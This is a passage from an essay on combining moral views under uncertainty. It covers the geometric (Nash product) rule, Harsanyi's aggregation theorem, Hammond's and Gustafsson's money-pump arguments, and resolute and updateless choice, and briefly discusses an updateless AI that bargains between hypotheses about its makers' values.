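This argument assumes that the zero point stays the same across menus. Suppose instead that each view's zero point is its worst outcome on the menu, and the menu contains only poverty relief, worth (1, 0), and the fair coin, worth (0.5, 0.5). The worst outcome is worth 0.5 to the poverty view and 0 to the animal view. Measured from these zero points, poverty relief is worth (0.5, 0) and the coin is worth (0, 0.5). Both options have a geometric mean of zero, so the agent may choose either, and this violation disappears.

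Even with a moving zero point, the rule is incompatible with expected utility theory. If the menu contains both causes and every lottery between them, the worst outcomes are again 0 and 0, and the rule selects only the fair coin toss. An agent who maximizes expected utility may be willing to toss a coin between two equally good options, but would be just as willing to pick either one without tossing. Peitler and Schlag (2024) state more generally, in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, that no social preference satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms would lead to the same choices as Nash's solution to the bargaining problem.

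The geometric rule can also produce a ranking if the zero point is the same for all decisions. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) describes how Kaneko and Nakamura did this for societies in 1979, by measuring everyone's gains from a single state that is among the worst imaginable for all, such as the death of every member. The product then assigns every eligible prospect a number that changes smoothly as the probabilities change. The resulting ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, so independence is the only one of the four axioms that it breaks.

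### Harsanyi's theorem

Other rules for combining moral views can break independence too. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) proved a theorem about combining the preferences of a society's members that also applies to combining moral views. If each view and the combined ranking obey expected utility theory, and ex ante Pareto holds, then the combined ranking orders options by a weighted sum of the views' satisfactions.

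The theorem uses a fuller version of ex ante Pareto that also covers ties. If every view has the same expectation from two options, they are equally good overall. If one view expects more from the first option and no view expects less, the first is better. (The geometric rule always respects the part about ties. It can fail the other part when a view's satisfaction is zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other views gain.)

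Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. Here is a version for the donor. Let V(a, b) be the combined value of an outcome worth a on the poverty view's scale and b on the animal view's. Set V(0, 0) = 0 for the outcome where neither cause gets anything, and V(1, 1) = 1 for an outcome where both get full funding. Now take the free vegetarian school meals, worth 0.7 on both scales, and compare two ways of using a fair coin:

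- In the joint toss, heads pays for the school meals and tails leaves both causes with nothing. The outcomes are worth (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 0).
- In the alternating toss, exactly one view gets something. The outcomes are worth (0.7, 0) and (0, 0.7).

Each view expects 0.35 from either toss, so by ex ante Pareto the two tosses are equally good overall. Because the combined ranking obeys expected utility theory, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its outcomes. Hence

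½V(0.7, 0.7) + ½V(0, 0) = ½V(0.7, 0) + ½V(0, 0.7).

Since V(0, 0) is zero, V(0.7, 0.7) = V(0.7, 0) + V(0, 0.7). The value of satisfying both views is the sum of the values of satisfying each one alone.

It remains to find those two values. On the poverty view, an outcome worth (0.7, 0) is exactly as good as a 70% chance of (1, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise. On the animal view, both are worth nothing. By ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall, and by expected utility theory the lottery is worth 0.7 × V(1, 0). The same reasoning for animals gives V(0, 0.7) = 0.7 × V(0, 1). Nothing here depends on the number 0.7, so in general

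V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum, and its weights are the values of fully satisfying one view and leaving the other with nothing.

With even credences, the geometric rule does not follow the proof's averaging step. It gives both tosses a score of 0.35, as ex ante Pareto requires. But both outcomes of the alternating toss score zero, so averaging them would give that toss a score of zero.

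The proof also assumes that satisfactions can occur in any combination. For instance, it needs an outcome worth 0.7 on one scale and nothing on the other. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi always relied on this assumption but stated it only in 1992. They consider it harmless because ethics can consider cases that are merely possible. They also note that other proofs do without it, though those proofs use harder mathematics and their weights may not be unique. The assumption needs a little more care with moral views than with people. Ann can have an apple while Bob has nothing, but two moral views judge the same events, and some pairs of theories are too alike for one to be fully satisfied while the other gets nothing. The donor's views don't have this problem, because each values only its own cause.

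### Three ways to respond

The donor with credences of 60% and 40% strictly prefers a 60/40 split to funding either cause alone. Drawing from the urn with six red balls and four blue ones gives each view the same expectation as that split. By the theorem, the donor and anyone else who strictly prefers such a split must do one of three things.

- Accept a weighted sum. The donor then gives up the strict preference for splitting and either funds one cause or is indifferent between all divisions of the money.
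- Give up independence for the combined ranking. The donor can then treat the urn as equal to the split, and so prefer it to both of its outcomes. The geometric rule takes this course.
- Sometimes overrule what every view prefers. The donor then ranks the urn below the split, and would still do so if someone added a little money to the urn's prizes, even though both views would then favour the urn.

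*Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about designing an AI to serve everyone's preferences, puts the theorem more strongly. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is one proposal for what such an AI should aim at.) It claims that any alternative to a weighted sum can lead to a choice that is bad for every member of the population. That follows if the AI itself obeys the four axioms, as the post assumes, but not for an agent that gives up independence. In a single decision, the geometric rule never selects an option if another eligible one gives every view a higher expectation.

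A donor who keeps independence, but whose valuations differ greatly from every weighted sum, must be prepared to overrule the views by a wide margin even when they agree. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, studies combined rankings that obey expected utility theory but may depart from ex ante Pareto by a limited amount. When every view finds one option at least as good as another, the combined utility of the first may fall short of the second's by at most ε. Nascimento proves that some weighted sum is then within ε/2 of the combined utility for every option.

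All three responses have defenders. Harsanyi took the theorem as an argument for adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list Diamond, and Epstein and Segal, as critics who reject the axioms for the combined ranking, independence in particular. Other critics, including Rabinowicz and Adler, reject ex ante Pareto under uncertainty and apply the principle only to outcomes that are certain. One could also deny that every moral view obeys expected utility theory, but this wouldn't help the donor, whose two views do obey it.

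### Where the weights come from

The theorem's premises don't determine how much weight each view gets, so a donor who accepts them still doesn't know where to send the money. The proof shows that the weights are V(1, 0) and V(0, 1), and that they sum to 1 if V(1, 1) = 1. A donor with 60% credence in the poverty view could give it a weight of 0.1 and still satisfy every premise. The theorem therefore supports using a weighted sum, but maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires a further argument that the weights should be credences and that the scales share a common unit.

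d’Aspremont and Mongin list three problems with the weights. If the theorem assumes only the part of ex ante Pareto that concerns ties, some weights could be zero or negative, so that satisfying a view counted for nothing or even made an option worse. The fuller principle rules this out. The weights might also fail to be unique. If the donor held two identical copies of the animal view, for example, only their combined weight would matter. The problem that remains is one that the economist Amartya Sen pressed against Harsanyi. The weights depend on the numerical scales. A weight of 0.4 on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a weight of 0.04 on a scale that runs from 0 to 10, so a weight means little until something fixes the unit.

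According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Harsanyi answered those who think such comparisons make no sense by arguing that anyone who satisfies the premises must act as if they could compare gains to different people. In the same way, a rational gambler must act as if they assigned probabilities. For moral views, this means a donor who obeys the axioms acts as if there were an exchange rate between the two scales, whether or not there is one. Philosophers disagree about where the rate comes from. Broome argued that the theorem presupposes comparisons between people, Jeffrey that we can derive them from a fair social ranking, and Nebel that the theorem neither presupposes them nor lets us derive them.

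Peitler and Schlag fix the weights by adding further axioms, including anonymity, which requires that swapping two people's preferences leave the social ranking unchanged. They also examine two conditions from the work of the economist Kenneth Arrow. The first requires that the ranking of options on a menu not depend on anyone's preferences about options off the menu. The second requires that removing an option from the menu not change the ranking of the rest. They consider both conditions too strict, because each rules out information that helps in judging the options. They prove that no rule satisfies both conditions together with anonymity, ex ante Pareto and expected utility theory. Relaxing either condition in the way they propose leaves exactly one rule, which stretches each person's scale to run from 0 to 1 and then adds the results. The two rules differ in whether 0 and 1 are the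 worst and best options on the menu or the worst and best of all possible options in the setting.

Anonymity gives every delegate equal weight, but the donor can still represent her credences by imagining three delegates for the poverty view and two for the animal view. Adding the delegates' stretched scales then weights the views 0.6 and 0.4, and the whole budget goes to poverty relief.

The two ways of stretching can lead to different choices. Peitler and Schlag borrow a case from Pearce with two options for five children. Under the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If only these two options set the scales, the extra toy is worth a full point to each of the four children and the cure is worth a full point to the fifth, so the first option wins by four points to one. If the scales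 also cover possible options in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing and the second option wins.

The person with 60% credence that eating meat is fine and 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism faces the same difficulty. If only eating and refraining set the scales, eating scores 0.6 and refraining scores 0.4, so a weighted sum recommends eating meat. It can recommend refraining only if the scales cover enough other options to show that the choice is trivial on one view and grave on the other.

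## The view that breaking independence makes an agent exploitable

As long as the job in California is possible, Alice and Bob want Atlanta as their fallback. Once they know there is no job, they prefer Boston under the geometric rule. The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Johan Gustafsson argue that rational preferences can't have this pattern. Each preference may look reasonable on its own, but the couple will have to act on both, one before they hear about the job and the other after.

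### Hammond's result

Hammond works with decision trees, which set out an agent's choices and the chance events between them in the order they happen. The argument goes back to *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988). *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates it as a theory about avoiding regret. Regret here means recognizing a mistake that one could have foreseen, so bad luck doesn't count. Hammond's illustration comes from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio for $93.85 because the difference looks trifling. Then he realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio.

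To avoid such mistakes, an agent's behaviour has to meet two demands.

- Seen from the start of the tree, it must lead to a prospect that the agent would have picked from a single menu of everything available at that point. An agent can do this by choosing the best plan and following it.
- The same must hold from every later point in the tree, where the menu contains only what the agent can still reach. Options that have gone, and chance events that turned out otherwise, have no influence.

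Hammond proves that an agent can meet both demands in every finite tree if and only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and obey independence. (If some events have no known probability, the preferences must also obey a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, which resembles independence but applies to those events.)

A very small decision tree is enough to derive independence. With probability p the agent reaches a choice between X and Y, and otherwise it gets Z. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y. When it reaches the choice, only X and Y are left, so it takes X. At the start, the agent therefore faces a lottery between X and Z. It must also have preferred to pick that lottery at the start, so it must prefer it to the lottery between Y and Z.

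For the couple, X is Boston, Y is Atlanta, Z is California and p is 0.2. If there is no job, they will choose Boston, so they end up following the plan "California, otherwise Boston". If they had been choosing between the two plans, they would have picked "California, otherwise Atlanta".

Gustafsson uses the same tree to argue that such people act against their own preferences whatever they do. If the couple plan to move to Boston, they choose that plan over another available one they like better at the time. If they plan to move to Atlanta, they will pass up a city they like better when the time comes. Gustafsson assumes only that it is irrational to follow a plan while preferring another available one, and that no one is forced to be irrational by having rational preferences.

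The converse of Hammond's theorem also holds, so agents who satisfy its conditions can meet both demands in every finite tree. This makes the couple's conflict harder to dismiss, because not everyone who makes plans has to face it. A defender of the geometric rule could still ask what harm it does to act against a preference one had last week, and the money pump is meant to show such a harm.

### A trader and the couple

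The simplest pump appears in *Money pumping*, a forum post about what goes wrong when an agent breaks each axiom. In the couple's case, they start with the plan "California, otherwise Boston". A trader charges them a small fee to replace Boston with Atlanta, which they prefer as a fallback. If the job falls through, the trader charges a second fee to replace Atlanta with Boston. They have then paid two fees to live where they would have lived without trading. If the job comes through, they have still paid the first fee for nothing.

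This pump works only on people who don't look ahead. If the couple know both offers are coming, they can see that they would undo the first swap, so they decline it.

*Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson's short 2022 book, contains a money pump that works because the couple look ahead. They know the whole series of offers in advance and start with the plan they like best, "California, otherwise Atlanta".

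1. Before the news about the job, a trader offers to lock in this plan. The fee lowers each partner's satisfaction by 0.005 wherever they end up living. If they pay, they have no more choices to make.
2. If they decline and the job comes through, they move to California.
3. If they decline and the job falls through, the trader lets them swap Atlanta for Boston at no charge.

The couple reason backwards from the last choice. They prefer Boston to Atlanta, so they would swap. If they decline the fee, they therefore get "California, otherwise Boston", with a product of 0.276. If they pay, Bob expects 0.84 − 0.005 = 0.835 and Alice expects 0.34 − 0.005 = 0.335, for a product of about 0.2797. They pay because this product is higher.

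They could have had the same plan by declining both offers. Whether or not the job comes through, they live in the same city as they would have if they had declined, and each is 0.005 worse off.

### What the pump assumes

Gustafsson's argument relies on three requirements of rationality.

- **Backward induction.** Agents predict their own later choices and take the predictions into account when they choose now.
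- **Unexploitability.** Agents who know what offers are coming don't pay for something they could keep for free.
- **Continuity of preference.** Someone who prefers one prospect to another would still prefer it at some small cost. This is a different condition from the continuity axiom of expected utility theory, which concerns probabilities.

The argument also assumes that the decision is possible, and it relies on two further principles. The first is decision-tree separability, on which whether an option is rational depends only on the part of the tree the agent can still reach. The second is that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to be irrational in even one possible situation.

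The couple would give up 0.005 to avoid the worse plan, so continuity of preference isn't in doubt here. The argument also doesn't need the full independence axiom. The couple strictly prefer Boston to Atlanta but strictly prefer the plan with Atlanta to the one with Boston, which violates even the weakest version of the axiom that Gustafsson considers. For that version, the argument needn't assume completeness or transitivity.

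A familiar weakness of backward induction is that it often requires agents to trust that they will choose rationally later, even after they have done something irrational. The pump avoids this problem because paying the fee ends the tree. If declining the fee were not irrational, the couple would still be rational when they came to choose between the cities, and would expect to be, so they would foresee choosing Boston. Declining would then lead to the plan worth 0.276, which they like less than paying, so declining would be irrational after all.

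*Money-Pump Arguments* also answers an objection by Thoma, who thinks the argument combines two standards that don't belong together. Backward induction makes sense if the aim at each moment is to get the best of what is then available. Hammond's demand that behaviour match the plan that was best at the start makes sense if the aim is to do well by one's initial preferences. After the job falls through, the first aim favours Boston and the second favours Atlanta. Gustafsson replies that the two aims never conflict for people who follow expected utility theory, so the conflict is a sign that the couple's preferences are at fault. This reply is convincing if both standards are binding. But someone who accepts only one standard can take the conflict as a reason to reject the other, and defenders of resolute choice reject the idea that only the remaining options count.

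### How much a trader could take

The highest fee f the couple would pay satisfies (0.84 − f)(0.34 − f) = 0.276, so f ≈ 0.0082. This is about 1% of the satisfaction Bob expects and 2.4% of what Alice expects. For other chances of a job offer, the highest fee never exceeds about 0.009. If the chance is 50% or less, they would pay nothing, because Atlanta is then no longer their preferred fallback.

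The donor could lose much more. Suppose the donor has even credences, must give the whole $10,000 to one cause, and will toss a fair coin, with heads for poverty relief and tails for animals. Someone will offer a second toss if the first lands heads. Since the donor prefers a fair coin toss to funding poverty relief for certain, they would toss again. That leaves only a 25% chance of funding poverty relief, and the score before the first toss falls from 0.5 to 0.433. The donor would sacrifice up to 13% of the budget, or about $1,340, to rule out the second toss, even though they could accept the result of the first toss for free.

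Whether the trader can collect repeatedly depends on which axiom the agent breaks. *Money pumping* calls a pump strong if it returns the agent to the starting position, so the trader can start again. People with cyclic preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, are open to strong pumps. Gustafsson describes a series of offers in which such a person makes a single payment of over $1,000,000. The geometric rule doesn't produce cycles if its zero point stays fixed. An agent that breaks only independence is open to a weak pump, in which a lottery is resolved along the way, so the trader needs a new lottery for each payment.

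The couple hear about the job only once, so the trader collects only once. The trader couldn't make more by selling them the same lock several times before the news. They pay to have no more choices, so they would pay nothing to a trader they expected to reopen the question.

For Gustafsson, any payment, however small, for something the agent could have kept for free shows that the agent's preferences are irrational. That is a reasonable position if the question is whether the geometric rule is a rational way to choose. But the size of the loss matters to someone deciding whether to use the rule, since losing 1% once is different from losing everything.

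### A loss to every view without a trader

Gustafsson also has an argument that involves neither a trader nor a fee. It concerns prioritarianism, the theory that benefits to people matter more the worse off those people are. A prioritarian adjusts each person's well-being by a function f before adding, and f rises more slowly at higher levels. With risky options there is a choice about when to make the adjustment. Ex post prioritarianism adjusts well-being in each possible outcome and then averages over chance. Ex ante prioritarianism averages first, so if e₁ and e₂ are two people's expected well-being, the value of a prospect is

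f(e₁) + f(e₂).

The logarithm has the required shape. If f is the logarithm, and two moral views with equal credence take the place of the two people, ex ante prioritarianism ranks prospects exactly as the geometric rule does. Both add the logarithms of the expectations, and the geometric rule's factor of ½ on each term doesn't change the ranking.

A well-known defect of the ex post theory is that it violates ex ante Pareto even when there is only one person. Suppose Alice can have a well-being of 1 for certain or toss a fair coin for 1.9 or 0.5. The coin toss gives her an expected well-being of 1.2, but the average of log 1.9 and log 0.5 is less than log 1, so the ex post theory requires the certain option. The ex ante theory requires the coin toss. Avoiding the violation has seemed a significant advantage of the ex ante theory, and the geometric rule shares it. Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante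 Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, proves that the advantage disappears when choices come after chance events.

Here is the proof with the donor's two views in place of two people. The donor again gives the views equal credence, and $10,000 for a cause counts as 1 on the scale of the view that favours it. A foundation tosses a fair coin to decide which of two offers to make. Both offers let the donor direct $10,000 to each cause, worth (1, 1). After heads, the alternative is $19,000 for poverty relief and $5,000 for animals, worth (1.9, 0.5). After tails, the alternative is the reverse, worth (0.5, 1.9).

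The donor chooses after the coin has landed. The uneven grant has a product of 1.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, which is less than 1, so a donor following the geometric rule chooses the even grant after heads, and for the same reason after tails. The table shows the expected value, before the toss, of each of the donor's four possible plans under each view.

| After heads / after tails | Poverty view | Animal view | Product |
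|---|---|---|---|
| Even / even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even / uneven | 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Uneven / even | 1.45 | 0.75 | 1.09 |
| Uneven / uneven | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 |

Always taking the uneven grant has a higher expected value on both views. The geometric rule also ranks that plan highest, and the plan the donor follows last, when it is applied to whole plans before the toss.

In this example, the geometric rule violates what Gustafsson calls the weak sequential ex ante Pareto principle, which forbids following a plan if another feasible plan gives every person a higher expectation. The rule never violates the corresponding principle in a single decision, but here two choices that each look like a sensible compromise together violate the sequential one. A donor who adds satisfactions with equal weights takes the uneven grant each time, since 1.9 + 0.5 is more than 2. With other fixed weights,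 that donor might take the even grant after one result of the toss, but would never follow a plan that is worse for both views than another available plan.

Gustafsson's proof works for every f of the required shape, because there is always a loss to one view that matters more than a slightly larger gain to the other, and the roles can be reversed when the coin lands the other way. Uneven credences don't prevent this. With 60% credence in the poverty view, suppose the alternatives to (1, 1) are (1.5, 0.5) after heads and (0.7, 1.7) after tails. They score about 0.97 and 0.998, while (1, 1) scores 1, so the donor turns both down. Accepting both would give each view an expected 1.1.

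The donor does better if lotteries are available at each choice. After heads, let x be the probability of the uneven grant. The two views expect 1 + 0.9x and 1 − 0.5x, and the product is

1 + 0.4x − 0.45x².

This is largest at x = 4/9, where the expected value is 1.4 on the poverty view and about 0.78 on the animal view. After tails, the two values are reversed, so before the toss the expected value is about 1.089 on each view. The lotteries reduce each view's loss from 0.2 to about 0.111 but don't remove it.

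Part of the loss remains because the donor uses different exchange rates between the two views after heads and after tails. After heads, with satisfactions of 1.4 and 0.78, a small gain for the animal view counts 1.8 times as much as an equal gain for the poverty view. After tails, the ratio is reversed. Both views would therefore gain if the donor favoured poverty relief a little more after heads and animals a little more after tails. Maximising a weighted sum never leaves such a gain available, because the exchange rate is fixed.

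One objection is that the better plan was never available, because before the toss the donor can't make their later self carry it out. Gustafsson answers that only the donor's own rule for choosing prevents this, and that rule is what is in dispute. Another objection is that nobody can intend to follow a plan they know they will abandon. Gustafsson thinks forming such an intention may be irrational but is still possible.

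### Foresight and rare offers

Looking ahead protects the couple from the simple pump but exposes them to Gustafsson's. If they didn't look ahead, they would expect to settle in Atlanta, so they would decline to pay for the lock and would then choose Boston. They would lose no money this way, but a trader could still take it with the simple pump. With the two grants, foresight can't change either choice, because the donor makes it after the coin has landed and has no later choices to consider. A donor who looked ahead before the toss could at most pay to be bound to the better plan, and under the geometric rule would give up nearly $2,000 of each cause's expected funding to do so.

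Brian Hedden has defended exploitable agents by comparing them to players in a prisoner's dilemma. Two rational players can end up with a result worse for both than another they could have reached together, and the same might be true of one person at two different times. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson replies that the players want different things, whereas the victim of a money pump has the same preferences throughout and ought to be able to coordinate. The couple's preferences do stay the same in one sense, as their ranking of cities and plans never changes. But under that ranking they prefer Atlanta as the fallback before the news and Boston after it, so their earlier and later selves disagree about where to go. For Gustafsson, the couple's fault is having a ranking that creates this conflict.

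The objection that such offers are rare has some force against the story about the trader, because a real trader would have to know the couple's preferences in some detail, approach them before the news, and convince them that the lock was final. Gustafsson answers that there is no such thing as rational luck, meaning that whether preferences are rational can't depend on whether their owner happens to meet a trader. Similarly, a person with contradictory beliefs is still inconsistent if nobody asks about them. The couple's case is also less artificial than it looks. They can choose Boston whether or not a trader offers it, so the pump only requires somebody willing to sell them a commitment to Atlanta, such as a builder who takes non-refundable deposits.

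Gustafsson's second argument needs only a chance event followed by a choice, not a strange or hostile offer. Many donors are in this position, because they decide what to fund after learning which opportunities have come up. The loss can also build up over repeated choices. Suppose the foundation repeats its coin toss and its offer a hundred times, and the donor judges each choice separately. Each view then ends up with 100. If the donor took the uneven grant every time, each view would get 120 on average, and there is a more than 99% chance that both would get over 100.

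### A lost fee and a loss to every view

The lost fee is in one respect a clearer sign of a mistake than the donor's loss, because the couple end up worse off than they needed to be in every outcome, while the donor loses only in expectation. If the coin lands heads, the even grant is better for animals than the alternative by $5,000.

But the donor's sequential loss is harder to excuse as a practical nuisance than a fee is. A fee matters on a moral view only because of what the money could have done, and the donor might regard it as a cost of taking both views seriously. The sequential loss is a loss by the standards of both views, so it is hard to see whose interests the compromise serves. The donor's credences in the two views sum to one, so the donor is certain that one of them is correct. Before the toss, they can therefore be certain that what they are going to do has a lower expected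 value on the correct view, whichever it is, than another plan they could follow.

The result also could undermine one of the main reasons for accepting the geometric rule, that it keeps ex ante Pareto while giving up independence. Gustafsson sees no good reason to accept ex ante Pareto for single choices but not for sequences of them. If that is right, a donor who gives up independence to avoid overruling the views when they agree ends up overruling them anyway over a sequence of choices.

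A defender could answer that expectations from before the toss stop mattering once the coin has landed, and that after heads the donor is right to protect the animal view from a bad result. But the geometric rule doesn't usually give views this kind of protection. If the foundation offered the donor a single choice before the toss, between the even grant for certain and a coin toss between the two uneven grants, the rule would choose the coin toss by 1.2 to 1, even though one cause would be sure to get only $5,000.

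## The view that keeping to a plan removes the exploitation

The money pump and the donor's sequential loss both depend on agents who judge their options afresh after a chance event. Garrabrant thinks the couple needn't do this. Suppose they plan on "California, otherwise Atlanta", the job falls through, and someone offers to switch them to Boston for a penny. Critics expect them to pay, but Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because they still count the worlds where the job came through. Bob had an 80% chance of California, and he does so well in those worlds that it is fair for him to take the loss in this one.

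### Choosing a plan and keeping to it

Garrabrant calls the couple updateless. They believe the bad news but still care about outcomes it has ruled out. An updateless agent works out which policy, covering every piece of news it might have received, was best before any news arrived. It then follows that policy instead of working out which option is best now.

Resolute choice, which Edward McClennen developed in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, leads to much the same behaviour. *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?* (Wakker, 1997) breaks it into four steps. The agent lists every plan that the decision tree allows, works out the probability of each outcome under each plan, chooses the plan with the best set of probabilities, and follows it throughout. Under the geometric rule, the best plan is the one with the largest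 product of expected satisfactions.

A resolute agent keeps to the plan it made, while an updateless agent keeps to the plan it would have made, even if it never made one. Garrabrant imagines that the couple were so sure of California that they never compared the other cities. When the job disappears, they can still work out that they would have picked Atlanta as their fallback, and go there.

A couple who keep to their plan have no reason to pay for the lock in Gustafsson's pump. They know they would refuse the later swap to Boston, so they can have "California, otherwise Atlanta" without paying the fee. If they started with Boston as the fallback, a trader could still charge them to replace it with Atlanta, but that would be an ordinary purchase, because they would get a plan they prefer and keep it.

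Keeping to a plan also removes the sequential loss. Before the toss, taking the uneven grant both times scores 1.44 and taking the even grant both times scores 1, so a committed donor takes the uneven grant however the coin lands. More generally, if another available plan gave every view a higher expectation, it would also have a larger product, and the agent would have chosen it. Gustafsson accepts that a resolute version of ex ante prioritarianism can avoid the sequential violation, but objects to it on other grounds.

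### What the defence has to give up

Hammond derived independence from two demands: behaviour must match the plan that was best at the start, and it must be best from every later point in the tree. In *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), Ihor Kendiukhov argues that critics of independence violations have misread this result, because an agent who always carries out the original plan is safe from a trader even if it drops the second demand and violates independence. Kendiukhov compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians spent two thousand years trying to derive from the other axioms before János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky described a consistent geometry without it.

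Sophisticated choosers predict what they will later want and plan around it, as the couple do when they reason backwards from the choice between the cities. Kendiukhov's essay originally said that this also protects them from exploitation, because they never abandon a plan. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that, on the usual definition, a money pump can still exploit them, as Gustafsson's can exploit the couple. Kendiukhov accepted the correction and added a note that, of the two approaches, only resolute choice gives protection.

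Kendiukhov's main example of a safe agent that violates independence is also still in dispute. It comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme in which agents maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. Such an agent bets as Kelly recommends if winnings compound, but maximizes expected wealth if each bet only adds or subtracts a fixed sum. Kendiukhov infers that the agent's ranking of two gambles can depend on what else is in the package, which independence forbids. One commenter replied that the agent's preferences over final wealth may be the same throughout, and that only the way bets determine final wealth changes. Kendiukhov answered that the growth-maximizer and someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of final wealth would choose differently when bets don't compound.

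A further comment notes that agents who obey independence also stick to their plans, so sticking to a plan doesn't show that someone violates independence. Kendiukhov would need a case where the growth-maximizer rejects the option that a fresh look favours, but the essay doesn't include one. The couple are a better example, because they go to Atlanta even though a fresh look favours Boston.

### The fixed weights inside a plan

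It is possible to say more exactly what the couple commit themselves to. Suppose an agent can mix plans, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which one to follow. Let s₁ and s₂ be the satisfactions that two views expect from the plan with the largest product, let t₁ and t₂ be what they expect from some other plan, and let p₁ and p₂ be the credences. If the agent shifts a tiny probability ε from the best plan to the other one, the logarithm of the product changes by about

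ε × [p₁(t₁ − s₁)/s₁ + p₂(t₂ − s₂)/s₂].

No shift can improve on the best plan, so the expression in brackets is never positive. Rearranging gives

(p₁/s₁)t₁ + (p₂/s₂)t₂ ≤ (p₁/s₁)s₁ + (p₂/s₂)s₂.

So the plan with the largest product also maximizes a weighted sum. Each view's weight is its credence divided by its satisfaction under that plan.

The couple's weights are 0.5/0.84 for Bob and 0.5/0.34 for Alice, so a unit of satisfaction for Alice counts about 2.47 times as much as a unit for Bob. With Bob's weight set to 1, the weighted sum is 1.74 for California, 1.44 for Atlanta and 1.34 for Boston. If they maximize this sum, they choose California if the offer comes and Atlanta if it doesn't. Once they have the weights, they can forget the product, and even the job, and still choose as they planned.

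This explains why the trader cannot exploit the committed couple. Within one decision tree, they act like people who maximize a weighted sum, and such people obey independence. A couple who simply add their satisfactions use the same weights in every decision, whereas the committed couple set new weights for each tree, based on what each partner can expect in it. If California had never been possible, they would have reached 0.6 and 0.3 in Boston, and Alice would have counted exactly twice as much as Bob.

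The result depends on the assumption that the agent can mix plans. Suppose credence is split evenly between two views and the only plans are worth (1, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 1) on those views. The middle plan has the largest product, but no weighted sum selects it, because any weights that rank it above one extreme plan rank it below the other. If the agent can toss a coin between the two extreme plans, the expected value is 0.55 on each view, so the coin toss beats the middle plan by both methods.

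The weights also leave some choices open. At the donor's 60/40 split, they are 0.6/0.6 and 0.4/0.4, which both equal 1, so the weighted sum ranks every division of the money equally. A tie also arises for the donor with even credences who tosses a fair coin between the causes and could toss again after heads. The implied weights rank a second toss equal to funding poverty relief, so only the original plan gives the donor a reason not to toss again. Proportional splits are always ties of this kind when the trade-off between the views is linear, so the weights can't replace the plan in those cases.

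The derivation also works in reverse. The geometric utilitarian theorem, from 2024, concerns efficient plans, which leave no way to make one party better off without making another worse off. Each such plan maximizes a weighted sum of satisfactions, and also a product of satisfactions with suitable exponents. Each party's exponent is its weight in the sum times the satisfaction it reaches, scaled so that the exponents add up to 1. For the couple, 1 × 0.84 and 2.47 × 0.34 are both 0.84, so the exponents are equal. An observer who watches an agent carry out one efficient plan therefore can't tell whether the agent maximizes a sum or a product.

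If every exponent is positive, the product has a single best point, which moves smoothly as the exponents change, but a small change in the weights of a sum can move the whole budget from one cause to another. Someone who wants policy to change gradually as their credences shift therefore has a reason to set the exponents and derive the weights from them.

### A proposal that keeps expected utility

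*Geometric UDT*, a post from November 2025, uses this relationship between products and sums to design a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed. The post considers an AI that is meant both to learn what its makers value and to be updateless, two aims that can conflict. Suppose the makers value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds, and the AI will soon see enough evidence to tell which. Filling a world with what they value is worth 90 if that is puppies and 100 if it is rainbows. The table gives the expected value of three policies.

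| Policy | Each hypothesis counts only the world where it is true | Each hypothesis counts both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever the evidence supports | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the best policy is to follow the evidence. The post calls the hypotheses in the last column "nosy neighbors". If puppies matter, they matter just as much in the world where the makers turn out to value rainbows. An updateless AI that maximizes expected value will then make rainbows whatever it observes.

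The post proposes letting the hypotheses bargain. If they can't agree, the AI acts as an updating agent would, and the AI chooses the policy with the largest product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In the last column, no policy is better for both hypotheses than following the evidence, so the AI follows the evidence. The post notes that the chosen policy always maximizes expected value under some set of probabilities, though not the ones the AI actually assigns. In this example those probabilities are 10/19 for puppies and 9/19 for rainbows, since 10 × 90 = 9 × 100. The proposal is therefore rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and the post contrasts it with Garrabrant's approach on this point.

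One commenter objected that if which world is real doesn't matter under either hypothesis, there is nothing to learn, and the AI should make rainbows because they take fewer resources to make. The reply was that this is right if the even odds describe what the makers want. If the odds instead describe doubt about what they truly value, always making rainbows could be a complete failure by their true values, and the bargain guards against that. The two sides are restating the disagreement between adding and multiplying, so neither gives the other much reason to change its view. The post also acknowledges that the rule stops giving guidance when two hypotheses are exact opposites, because any gain for one is a loss for the other and no policy has a positive product. Moral views can be opposed in this way, as when one holds that creating happy people is good and another that it is equally bad.

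### Acting against a present preference

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson argues against resolute choice by distinguishing six accounts of what a resolute agent does and finding fault with each. The table applies these accounts to the couple after the job has fallen through.

| Account | What the couple do | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | Go to Atlanta although they prefer Boston | It is irrational to choose against one's overall preference at the moment of choice |
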